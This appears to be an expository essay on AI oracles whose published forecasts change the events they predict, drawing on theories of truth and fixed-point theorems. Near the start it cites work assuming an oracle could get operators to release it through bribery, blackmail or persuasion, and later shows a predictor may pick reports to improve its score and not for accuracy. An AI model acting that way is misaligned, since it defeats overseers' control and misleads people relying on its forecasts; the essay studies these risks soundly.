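# When an AI Predictor's Answer Changes What It Predicts: Groundedness, Stable Answers and Limits on Questions

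## How a prediction can change what it predicts

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Any further action is left to the people who read the answers. Most of the questions of interest are about the future, and most of the answers are probabilities, such as the chance that a certain bank fails this month. People ask these questions because they intend to act on the answers. When they do, the answer becomes one of the causes of the event it describes, and there may then be one correct answer, several, or none.

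The idea of building oracles came from a worry about systems that act. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered the oracle as a way to use a very capable AI without letting it act freely in the world, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous. The argument for oracles is that a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running and gather power, because both help with nearly everything else, while a system that only reports what it believes might never acquire goals of that kind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the current version of this hope in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a predictor that forecasts what agents will do and what actions will cause, without choosing its forecasts to influence what happens or having any stake in the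 results.

An AI predictor's answers have effects whether or not anybody intends them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed system can affect the world through what it tells people. They plan for the worst and assume that at least one of the possible outputs would eventually lead the operators to release the system, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or persuasion. A less obvious problem can arise without lies or escape, when a forecast is accurate only because people believed it.

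Much simpler software already influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The site therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This prediction is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A traffic service's prediction that a road will be empty is self-defeating, because drivers switch to that road and fill it. Machine learning researchers call both kinds performative predictions, meaning predictions that influence the outcome they are about.

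How much this matters for an oracle depends on how many people act on its answers, and people now have better reason to do so. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8 on ForecastBench, an index of forecasting accuracy, against 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster", a human with an unusually good record. (Giving every question a 50% chance scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.) The humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a head-to-head contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily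 be due to chance.

### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that the oracle announces for an event, and f(p) the probability that the event has once people have read p and responded to it. The map f is called the reaction function. The single number f(p) accounts for everything between the announcement and the event, including who reads the answer, how much they trust it, what they do, and what other people do after seeing them act. An answer p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p, which means that it is still correct after the oracle has announced it.

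Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have an example that is simple enough to work through by hand. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to take their money out. Readers use the number when they decide whether to take out theirs. The reaction function is

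f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero only at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the self-consistent answers. The chance of a run is 0.1 if the newspaper prints 0.1 and 0.9 if it prints 0.9, even though the bank's books are the same in both cases.

Any other number is wrong as soon as it appears. Suppose the AI considers printing 0.5. The product is then 0.4 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.016, and f(0.5) = 0.5 − 0.024 = 0.476, so the announcement would be slightly too high. The obvious repair is to print 0.476 instead. But readers would react to that number too, and f(0.476) is about 0.446. The corrections keep going down: after ten of them the figure is about 0.116, and it is closing in on 0.1. Starting from 0.7 the same procedure runs upwards. It gives f(0.7) = 0.718, then about 0.738, then about 0.759, and after ten steps 0.880, on the way to 0.9. (These are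 best thought of as calculations that the AI makes before it prints anything. Real depositors who watched a newspaper revise its forecast ten times would react to the revisions as well.)

An announcement of exactly 0.6 is as accurate as the other two answers. But announcing 0.61 produces a true chance of about 0.612, and announcing 0.59 produces about 0.588, so repeated correction moves the figure further from 0.6 each time. Trial and correction may therefore fail to find a self-consistent answer, meaning one that remains accurate when announced.

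The people asking normally don't know f. Oesterheld and colleagues assume this too, but they assume that the oracle does know f, and they take f(p) to be what the oracle itself believes after predicting p. This assumption seems right for a very capable system, but it is uncomfortable because a depositor who reads 0.9 in a newspaper can't tell that 0.1 would have been just as accurate.

Only the effects of an announcement count in f, not the facts it reveals. If a well-informed oracle publishes 0.9, a reader may infer that the bank has made bad loans and withdraw money. The withdrawal counts in f, but the bad loans don't, because they would be just as bad whatever number the oracle published. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, therefore has the oracle treat its own answer as an intervention, as if somebody had set the number by hand.

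We also need the baseline, which is the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The formula for the bank does not include it, because the formula covers only numbers that the newspaper might print. Suppose the chance of a run would be 0.3 with no forecast in the paper. If the oracle printed 0.3, its forecast would match the baseline, but printing it would change the chance of a run to f(0.3) = 0.246.

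The gap can be much wider. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the oracle predicts a company's profit instead of a probability. The actual profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6, because the forecast encourages investors and customers. The self-consistent prediction solves x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. Both 6 and 10.5 are defensible answers to "what will this company earn?", but 6 is the profit if no forecast is made, and 10.5 is the profit if the oracle predicts 10.5.

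The phrase "gives no answer" is also somewhat ambiguous. Heitzig takes the baseline to be the reaction to a refusal. If depositors know that the newspaper publishes a figure every Monday, they may react when it is missing, so the chance of a run after a visible refusal may differ from the chance if nobody had thought of asking.

### One answer, several or none

If an announcement has no effect on the event, as with an eclipse forecast, f is flat and the baseline is the only self-consistent answer. An announcement can also have a large effect and still leave only one self-consistent answer. In the profit forecast, each extra unit of predicted profit adds 0.6 to the real profit, yet 10.5 is the only prediction that comes true.

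The bank question has several answers that would come true if announced. So does a question in a story that Heitzig tells, where a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed while her investors look on. An announced 0.1 comes true because the investors withhold their money, and 0.9 comes true because they invest heavily. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously, like the 0.6 in the bank example. Heitzig thinks that questions usually have several such answers. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the profit forecast has only one. It is more plausible for questions about confidence, where people act largely on what they expect others to do, and many of the questions people would want to ask an oracle are of this kind.

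The bank story can be changed so that no answer is self-consistent. Suppose the central bank guarantees all deposits if the newspaper prints 0.5 or more, and does nothing otherwise. The chance of a run is 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.8 without it. Printing a number below 0.5 therefore leaves the chance at 0.8, while printing 0.5 or more lowers it to 0.1, so every possible announcement is off by more than 0.3. This happens because the chance of a run jumps when the printed number reaches 0.5. A reaction function that changes smoothly always has at least one fixed point.

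### Three separate questions

Discussions of self-referring forecasts tend to conflate three questions: whether the event will have a truth value, whether there is a correct answer to announce beforehand, and whether the oracle has any reason to announce it.

By the end of the month it will be true or false that the bank has suffered a run, even in the version with the central bank, where every published forecast fails. What happens to the bank is therefore not paradoxical, and an outsider can predict it without difficulty. Economists have long distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can alter events, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner adopt the distinction. Someone who knows that the newspaper is about to print 0.6, and tells nobody, can give the exact chance of a run: 0.1 if the central bank has made its promise, and 0.6 if it hasn't.

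Whether there is a correct answer to announce depends on f. In the central-bank version there is none, and an oracle that understood every depositor perfectly would only understand better why each number fails. In the original version there are three correct answers, and more information would not help the oracle choose among them, because f already reflects all the information there is. The facts about the bank and its depositors determine what would follow from each announcement, but not which announcement to make.

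That an answer is correct does not yet give the oracle a reason to announce it. What a system has reason to report depends on how its designers reward or train it, and the standard tool is a proper scoring rule: a formula for scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score, provided that the report cannot affect the outcome. The usual example is the quadratic score. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the forecaster a penalty of (y − p)². Suppose that the forecaster believes the chance is 0.3. Reporting 0.3 then brings an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 brings 0.25, and so does reporting 0.1. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

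(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p = q. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, so they do best by reporting honestly.

When q is replaced by f(p), both terms depend on the report, so the proviso in the definition fails. The penalty for misreporting is zero at each of the bank's three self-consistent answers, but the total expected penalty is 0.24 at 0.6 and only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. A predictor that optimises only its score therefore has an incentive to avoid 0.6 that has nothing to do with honesty. The score gives it no reason to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the bank probably survives in one case and probably doesn't in the other. The incentive doesn't reliably favour self-consistent answers either, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the report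 with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point.

An oracle would need the right goals to pick whichever accurate answer is best for people, and so print 0.1, but the point of building an oracle was to avoid having to give it any goals. Rubi and Johannes consider this kind of choice in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. In their example, everyone trusts an oracle to predict the stock market, so a forecast of rising prices and a forecast of falling prices would each come true. They would like the oracle to choose the better one for humanity.

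## What theories of truth say about questions that refer to their own answers

The bank forecast is hard to analyse because its accuracy depends on how thousands of depositors react. Some questions cause the same problem even when nobody reacts to the answer. Suppose an oracle can answer only yes or no, and somebody asks it, "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, it has not answered no, so its answer is wrong. If it answers no, the correct answer was yes, so this answer is wrong too.

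The liar sentence, which philosophers have known since antiquity, is closely related to this question. It reads "This sentence is false", and it is false if it is true and true if it is false. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", leads to no contradiction, but it could equally be true or false, and nothing in the world determines which. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke 1975) is the most influential modern treatment of such sentences. Kripke and the logicians who followed him were writing about sentences, not predictors, and none of them claimed that their theories would work if applied to oracles.

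### Building up the truths in stages

The standard way to avoid the liar paradox had been Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Each language has a word for truth that applies only to sentences of the languages below it, so no sentence can be about its own truth. Kripke objected that people who talk about truth can't assign these levels in advance. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, Nixon says the same about Dean, and each means to include the other's remark. In Tarski's hierarchy they can't both do this, because each remark would have to rank above the other. But if Dean has told a single truth about Watergate elsewhere, Nixon's remark is false, whether or not Dean's remark is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

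Kripke therefore used one truth predicate and let it be partial. At any stage the predicate has an extension, which is the set of sentences that count as true so far, and an antiextension, the set that count as false. For every other sentence it is undefined. The construction goes like this:

1. Start with a language that has no word for truth, in which every sentence is simply true or false. "Snow is white" is an example.
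2. Add the word "true", with nothing yet in its extension or antiextension.
3. Evaluate every sentence using the verdicts available so far. A negation is true if the negated sentence is false, false if it is true, and undefined otherwise. "A or B" is true as soon as one part is true, false if both parts are false, and undefined otherwise.
4. Put the sentences that came out true into the extension and those that came out false into the antiextension, and return to step 3.

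At stage 0, "Snow is white" is true, but "'Snow is white' is true" is undefined because the truth predicate has not yet been defined for any sentence. At stage 1 the second sentence is also true, and at stage 2 so is the sentence formed by quoting it and adding "is true".

The construction depends on the rule in steps 3 and 4 being monotone, which means that adding verdicts to the input never removes or reverses a verdict in the output. The evaluation rules guarantee this because they give a compound sentence a value only when the parts that already have values are enough to fix it. For example, once "Snow is white" is true, "Snow is white or S" is true whatever verdict S gets, if any. The rule would not be monotone if "not S" counted as true merely because S had no verdict yet, since S could become true at the next stage and reverse the verdict on "not S".

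Verdicts therefore only accumulate, and since the set of sentences is fixed, the process must eventually stop producing new ones. This can take infinitely many stages. For example, "Every sentence in the series that begins with 'Snow is white' is true" can get a verdict only after every sentence in the series has one. Kripke then pools the verdicts from all the finite stages and continues from there. The process ends at a fixed point, where evaluating every sentence again returns the same verdicts. This is the least fixed point, because every other fixed point contains all of its verdicts.

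Kripke used fixed points to define terms that philosophers had used only loosely. A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point.

### Five questions for an oracle

Let the oracle have already answered yes to the first of these questions:

1. Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?
2. Is your answer to the first question correct?
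3. Will you answer yes to this question?
4. Will you answer no to this question?

We keep a record of correct answers instead of a set of true sentences. Questions 3 and 4 are about what the oracle will do, so they fit Kripke's theory only if we assume the oracle's replies are always correct. Under that assumption, "Will you answer yes?" amounts to "Is yes the correct answer?"

At stage 0 the record is empty, but the rain question already has a correct answer, because it depends only on the weather. Suppose it will rain. At stage 1 the record contains that answer, so question 2 also has a correct answer, which is yes. (If it were going to stay dry, the correct answer would be no.) At stage 2 the record contains both answers, and no more are added after that.

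Questions 3 and 4 never get an answer in this way. We could evaluate question 3 only if its answer were already in the record, so there is no first stage at which the answer can enter. The same goes for question 4. The two differ when we enter an answer by hand and evaluate again. For question 3, the rule returns whichever answer we entered, so yes and no are both consistent, as with the truth-teller. For question 4, the rule returns the opposite of what we entered, so no fixed point contains an answer to it, and the question is paradoxical, like the liar.

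A fifth question adapts another of Kripke's examples, the sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true":

5. Will you give this question an answer, either yes or no?

"Yes" is correct if the oracle gives it, but "no" can't be, because "no" is itself an answer. But no stage of Kripke's construction settles this question either, because its answer depends on its own entry in the record.

| Question | Stage at which it gets an answer | Self-consistent answers | Status |
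|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rain in Oslo | 0 | one | grounded |
| 2. First answer correct? | 1 | one | grounded |
| 3. Will you answer yes? | never | yes and no | ungrounded, not paradoxical |
| 4. Will you answer no? | never | none | paradoxical |
| 5. Will you answer at all? | never | yes | ungrounded, not paradoxical |

Kripke argued that paradoxical sentences can't be identified by their wording alone. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and says nothing else about Watergate. This would ordinarily be unproblematic. But if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false, and his one remaining assertion is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", both remarks are paradoxical, even if neither man realizes it. The same problem arises with questions to an oracle. "Will you answer no to the last question on today's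 list?" is harmless if the last question is about Oslo, but if it is itself the last question, it is equivalent to question 4.

### Tracing what an answer depends on

Kripke's construction starts from facts about snow and rain and works upwards. One can also start with a sentence and work downwards, asking what its truth value depends on, what that depends on in turn, and whether the search ever ends. Stephen Yablo gave such an account of dependence in 1982. Leitgeb's *What Truth Depends On* (2005) gives a different one that keeps to ordinary two-valued logic.

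Leitgeb considers every set of sentences that might be the extension of "true". A sentence A depends on a set S if, for any two such extensions X and Y,

if A has different truth values under X and Y, then X and Y differ on some member of S.

A sentence A depends on a set of sentences S if A's truth value can't change unless some member of S goes in or out of the extension of "true", the set of sentences counted as true. "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" depends on the set containing just "2 + 2 = 4", and the liar sentence depends on the set containing just itself. "Every sentence is either true or not true" is about all sentences, including itself, but it depends on the empty set because it holds under every extension. The grounded sentences are those that depend, directly or through other sentences, only on facts that have nothing to do with truth.

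The definition carries over to oracles if we replace extensions with possible replies. The correct answer to a question depends on the reply if changing the reply could change the correct answer. If the oracle can't stay silent, the correct answer to question 5 is yes whichever reply it gives, so the answer doesn't depend on the reply and the question is unproblematic by this standard. Kripke's stages don't capture this because their rule for "or" requires one part to be true first, even where every way of filling the gap would give the same result. Kripke also allowed a more generous rule, supervaluation, under which a sentence is true if it would be true under every way of filling the gaps, or every way in some restricted class.

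In other cases Leitgeb's definition is stricter than Kripke's. Consider "Is yes the correct answer to question 1 or to question 4?" If it is going to rain, Kripke's rule returns yes at stage 1, since one true part is enough. Leitgeb's definition also covers extensions on which the first part fails, so the answer depends on both questions, and the whole question is left out of the grounded set because question 4 is paradoxical. This seems too strict for an account of truth, but it is practical for screening questions, because one can reach the verdict without knowing whether it will rain. In *Truth, Dependence and Supervaluation*, Meadows argues that Leitgeb's definition is missing something, and shows that the repaired definition is equivalent to a version of Kripke's construction with supervaluation.

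Why not simply admit every question that causes no trouble? For sentences, this corresponds to a proposal by the philosopher Paul Horwich, to apply the principle "'A' is true if and only if A" wherever it doesn't lead to paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes what went wrong. Vann McGee proved that there are uncountably many largest consistent collections of such instances, and that no mechanical procedure can list the members of any of them. The first half of the problem shows up with just two questions on an oracle's list:

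- Question A: Will you answer yes to question B?
- Question B: Will you answer no to question A?

If the oracle receives only one of the two questions, the correct answer is no, because the oracle will never answer the other. If it receives both, no pair of answers is correct. Anyone who wanted to admit as many questions as possible would have to exclude one of the two, with no reason to prefer either. Requiring groundedness avoids this arbitrary choice by excluding both.

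### Revising a guess

The main rival to Kripke's approach is the revision theory of truth, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta devised independently and Gupta later developed with Nuel Belnap. It has no undefined sentences. One starts with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true, works out what would be true if the guess were right, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. The theory classifies each sentence by how its truth value changes over the whole sequence. A sentence that eventually settles on true from every starting guess is categorically true.

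The liar flips between true and false forever, while the truth-teller keeps its first guessed value. The corrections to the bank forecast behave much like this. In the central-bank version they alternate between 0.8 and 0.1 forever, and in the original version where they end up depends on the starting number.

Revision also finds answers that Kripke's stages miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* has an example with three connected sentences, which becomes the following set of questions:

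- Question C: Will you answer yes to question D or to question E?
- Question D: Will you answer yes to question C?
- Question E: Will you answer no to question C?

If the starting guess is no for C, yes for D and no for E, the correct answers given those replies are yes, no and yes. If the replies are revised to match, the correct answers become yes, yes and no, and further revision changes nothing. Every other starting guess leads to these same replies, which are the only consistent set. But under the evaluation rules above, Kripke's process can't assign an answer to C until D or E has one, and can't assign one to D or E until C has one, so it never assigns an answer to any of them.

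One can defend Kripke by pointing out that the least fixed point was meant to contain only what we must accept given the facts, starting from nothing, and that other fixed points do give these three sentences values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), an older version of the same entry, reports Gupta and Belnap's reply. If all the fixed points are acceptable, the facts don't determine what "true" applies to, because the truth-teller is true in some, false in others and undefined in the rest. Gupta and Belnap think the facts should determine this, and they identify the meaning of "true" with the revision rule, which the facts do determine, rather than with any particular set of sentences.

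Their view suits oracles well. The reaction function f describes the bank question completely, which no single probability does, and f plays the same role for forecasts as the revision rule does for truth. Revision is a less reliable way to find an answer to print, because it can miss a self-consistent answer, such as 0.6 in the bank question.

### A test for questions

These theories suggest that questions put to an oracle should be grounded. To check a question, we can trace everything its correct answer depends on, including people's actions and the oracle's replies to other questions, then what each of those things depends on, and so on. The question is grounded if every path comes to an end and none leads back to the oracle's reply to that same question. The correct answer is then the same whatever the oracle replies, so f is flat, as it is for an eclipse forecast.

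The rain question passes, since its paths lead to air pressure and sea temperature. Question 2 passes too, although it is about the oracle, because its paths lead to a reply the oracle has already given and then to the weather. The bank question fails because one path leads from the run to the depositors, then to the newspaper, and then to the oracle's reply to that same question.

The test has to cover all the known questions that the oracle will answer. Testing each question by itself would miss the loop between questions A and B, because neither is about its own answer and the loop appears only when both are on the list.

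The requirement that every path must end matters only when there are infinitely many questions, since otherwise a path that never returns must run out. Yablo also discovered an example of this kind, an infinite list of sentences that each say "All the later sentences are untrue". Similarly, suppose an oracle that runs forever is asked every morning, "Will all your later answers be no?" If it correctly answers yes one day, all later answers are no, including the next day's. But the next day's no is then wrong, because all the answers after it are no as well. So an oracle that is always right can never answer yes. But if it always answers no, then all its later answers are no, and it should have answered yes. No question in the series is about its own answer or an earlier one, though philosophers still argue over whether Yablo's list is circular in some less obvious way. The problem disappears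 if the oracle shuts down after a thousand days. The correct answer is then yes on the last day, because there are no later answers, and no on every earlier day.

### Where the analogy gives out

In the theories of truth, a sentence depends on other sentences because of what it means. "Will the bank suffer a run this month?" doesn't mention the oracle, so a logician looking only at meanings would class it with "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" It fails the test because its answer depends on what depositors do after reading the forecast in the newspaper. This makes the condition much harder to check for oracles than for sentences. While Kripke's examples require knowing what Nixon and Jones have said, the bank example requires knowing how depositors will react to the forecast, which may be as hard to predict as the run.

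Another difference is that the liar has no truth value in Kripke's theory, whereas "Will you answer no to this question?" has a correct answer once the oracle has replied, just as the bank question has one at the end of the month. But the oracle itself can't give that answer. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman 1992) has a similar case. Jack says that what he is saying now is nonsense, and Jill agrees. Jack seems to have spoken nonsense, while Jill has made a sensible remark about it. In the same way, a second oracle can correctly predict that the first will reply yes to question 4, as long as its prediction doesn't influence the first. Whether a question is grounded therefore depends on which oracle is asked and who hears the answer, as well as on the question itself.

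For the same reason, an oracle that may decline to answer is in a better position than a theory of truth that calls the liar sentence undefined. Such a theory faces a new paradox with the sentence "This sentence is either false or undefined", which seems to be true if it is undefined. The corresponding question for the oracle is "Will you either answer no or decline to answer?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so the oracle declines. Yes is then the correct answer, but the oracle has made no mistake, and it could truthfully explain that neither reply would have been correct if given.

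Causal influence also comes in degrees, whereas the test only asks whether there is a path. Strictly applied, it would exclude nearly every question about human affairs, since almost anything people do could respond slightly to what they read. Suppose that a forecast can move the chance of some event from its baseline by at most 0.01. Printing the baseline is then off by at most 0.01, which is close enough for almost any purpose. It seems more useful to ask how far the true probability varies across all the numbers that the oracle might announce. For the bank it runs from about 0.08 to about 0.95. (The size of the error is a poor guide to this. No number that the newspaper could print is off by more than about 0.08, because the depositors' behaviour follows the forecast so closely.)

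A question can lie on a loop and still have exactly one self-consistent answer, as questions C, D and E and the profit forecast do. Groundedness is therefore sufficient for a well-defined answer but not necessary, and a rule that admits only grounded questions would exclude some that an oracle could answer accurately. One reason to accept that loss in some cases is that the correct answer to a grounded question is the same whether or not the oracle announces it, whereas the company's profit is 10.5 only because the oracle predicts it.

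## When an accurate public prediction exists, and what to report when none does

Social scientists were debating forecasts that change what they predict long before anyone thought of building an AI oracle. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people's reactions can make them wrong. Suppose an institute forecasts a high price for wheat. Farmers read the forecast and plant more, and the extra wheat lowers the price. If the institute allows for this and forecasts a low price, farmers plant less and the price rises.

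In two 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls that sway voters, replied that some forecast may still be accurate after it is published. (Accounts differ on whom they were answering. Heitzig names Morgenstern, while Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the discussion to Robert Merton's 1948 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies.) As an invented example, suppose the price of wheat will be 300 minus half the price that farmers expect, and that farmers believe the institute. A forecast of 250 then leads to a price of 175, and a forecast of 175 leads to a price of 212.5, but a forecast of 200 is accurate because it leads to a price of 200.

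### Crossing the diagonal

For a single probability, we can show the general argument on a graph. The announced probability p runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting probability f(p) runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The self-consistent answers are the points where the curve of f meets the diagonal line f(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be more than 1. If f is continuous, the curve has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

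We can also use the picture to find a self-consistent answer by repeatedly halving an interval. In the bank example, f(0.5) is 0.476, which is below the diagonal, so the curve must cross the diagonal to the left of 0.5. At 0.25, f is about 0.199, also below the diagonal, so there must be a crossing to the left of 0.25. Further halving converges to 0.1. If f is continuous, this method always converges to a self-consistent answer, while repeated correction may not.

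Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, and that publication adds no great difficulty. This is fair as a claim that an accurate public forecast exists. But Palacio-Vera points out how much their forecaster has to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose that farmers would have expected a price of 220 without a forecast, and now expect a price halfway between 220 and whatever the institute publishes. The self-consistent forecast is then 196, and an institute that publishes 200 because it thinks farmers trust it completely will see a price of 195. The error is small here, but the institute can't avoid it without knowing how much farmers trust its forecasts.

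It is usually reasonable to assume that f is continuous if the oracle is unsure how high the forecast must go before each depositor withdraws. The number of withdrawals may rise in steps as the forecast passes each depositor's limit, but f is the probability of a run, and under this uncertainty a small change in the forecast usually changes that probability only slightly. The assumption is much less safe when one person or institution decides everything at a published cut-off, as the central bank did.

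### Many forecasts at once, and exactly one answer

A newspaper might print the chance of a run for each of twenty banks, and depositors at one bank might react to the numbers for the others. The diagonal argument no longer applies, but the 1954 papers used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer that does. The theorem is that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region of ordinary n-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A list of twenty probabilities is a point in a twenty-dimensional cube, which meets these conditions. So if the actual chances depend continuously on the printed ones, there is at least one list in which every number is still correct after the newspaper prints it.

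Without convexity, a continuous map from a set to itself may have no fixed point. A quarter turn of a flat ring, for example, moves every point of the ring, because the only point it leaves in place is the center, which is in the hole.

Continuity can also fail in less obvious ways when the model covers a whole economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

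Brouwer's theorem doesn't tell us how many fixed points there are. For exactly one, the usual condition comes from Stefan Banach, and it limits how strongly the announcement can influence the event. Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two announcements p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L |p − q|.

The smallest L that works is called the Lipschitz constant of f. If p and q were both self-consistent, f(p) − f(q) would equal p − q, so the inequality would require the distance between them to be at most L times itself. When L is below 1, that is possible only if the distance is zero, so there can't be two different self-consistent answers. By Banach's theorem, one does exist, and repeated correction converges to it from any starting point, with the error shrinking by at least the factor L at each step. In the profit forecast, L is 0.6, and corrections starting from 6 give 7.8, 8.88,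 9.53 and 9.92, approaching 10.5. In the bank example, the curve climbs more steeply than the diagonal around 0.6, so the condition fails, which allows three self-consistent answers.

Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique self-consistent answer. If f is continuous and always falls as p rises, it crosses the diagonal exactly once, however strong the reaction. So Morgenstern's self-defeating forecasts have exactly one self-consistent answer when the reaction is continuous. Repeated correction may not find it, though. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, the answer is 0.5, but a first guess of 0.3 leads to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever.

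Palacio-Vera makes a related distinction between "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. If there are enough hermits, the group settles into a stable outcome, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it correctly in public, even without knowing how many people will believe the prediction. If everyone is a tracker, a correct public prediction may be possible where a correct private one isn't, provided that everybody believes the forecaster. These results are therefore more encouraging for traffic forecasts than for forecasts about bank runs.

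### When the curve jumps

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes the simplest failure, an easily built box that takes in a prediction of whether it will flash its red or green light and then flashes the other one. An oracle that has to tell the box "red" or "green" will always be wrong, much as with the liar-like question. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here, because a set of two separate answers isn't convex.

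If the oracle instead announces a probability p that the box will flash green, whether any announcement can be accurate depends on how the box responds to p. If the box flashes green with probability 1 − p, announcing 0.5 is accurate. If it flashes red whenever p is 0.5 or more and green whenever p is less, no announcement is accurate. A box can make every announcement wrong only if its probability of flashing green jumps at some value of p, because a probability that varied continuously with p would equal p somewhere.

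Jumps can occur even when nobody is trying to defy the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose the prediction is a student's chance of graduating, the threshold is 0.5, and the student's actual chance is 0.9 with extra help and 0.1 without it (these numbers are invented). The counsellors act sensibly and want the student to do well, yet every forecast is off by at least 0.4, for the same reason as with the central bank's guarantee.

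### Does a contrarian refute predictability?

Philosophers have used contrarians to argue that even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen, it doesn't follow that somebody with enough knowledge could predict everything. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that a contrarian can defeat a prediction even when nobody announces it to her. His contrarian knows what data the predictor has and can work out whatever follows from them. If the data imply that she will choose A, she works this out and chooses B. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

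Scriven thought the contrarian could defeat statistical predictions too. If the predictor concludes that she will pick from the first half of her options r per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule fails when r is 50, because she then does what the predictor expected. To defeat every statistical forecast, she would need a rule with a jump, like the second version of the box.

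David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson gave a more damaging reply in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Scriven's contrarian repeats the predictor's calculation, and the predictor's calculation has to cover everything the contrarian does, including this repetition. The more either of them calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven's argument therefore works only if both can have enough computing power to finish, each against the other, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that this is possible. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, and if only the contrarian does, the predictor has to guess. They accept only the weaker claim that for any given predictor there is some contrarian it can't predict, which doesn't imply that there is a contrarian no predictor could predict.

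This reply seems right about secret predictions, but it doesn't help an oracle whose answers people read. Ismael feeds the prediction straight into the contrarian device, so the device has nothing to calculate and a faster predictor has no advantage. On Ismael's diagnosis, the prediction is one of the causes of the device's behaviour, so every way of calculating the result has to include it. This is compatible with determinism, which doesn't imply that a predictor within the universe can know the state of the whole. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, reports a more deflationary view, that it is logically impossible for an infallible predictor to meet a working device of this kind, and that logical impossibilities need no explanation. Dorst would still prefer an explanation, and looks for it in the nature of physical laws. The parties to this later debate agree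 that the contrarian rules out only public prediction. An observer whose prediction never reaches the device could get it right, just as an outsider could with the bank.

### Choosing the report at random

In the student's case, one remedy is for the oracle to randomise its forecast. Suppose there are many such students, and the oracle reports 0.49 for half of them and 0.51 for the other half. The first half get help and 90 per cent of them graduate, while the second half get none and 10 per cent graduate. Overall, half the students graduate, which matches the average forecast of 0.5.

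So the averages match, but each report is off by 0.41. A student with a forecast of 0.49 really has a chance of 0.9, and one with a forecast of 0.51 has a chance of 0.1. The errors cancel out in the average, which may satisfy someone auditing the school's records but doesn't help a parent. The proportions also depend on the case. In the central-bank version of the bank example, where the chance of a run is 0.8 or 0.1, the newspaper would have to print 0.49 about 57 per cent of the time.

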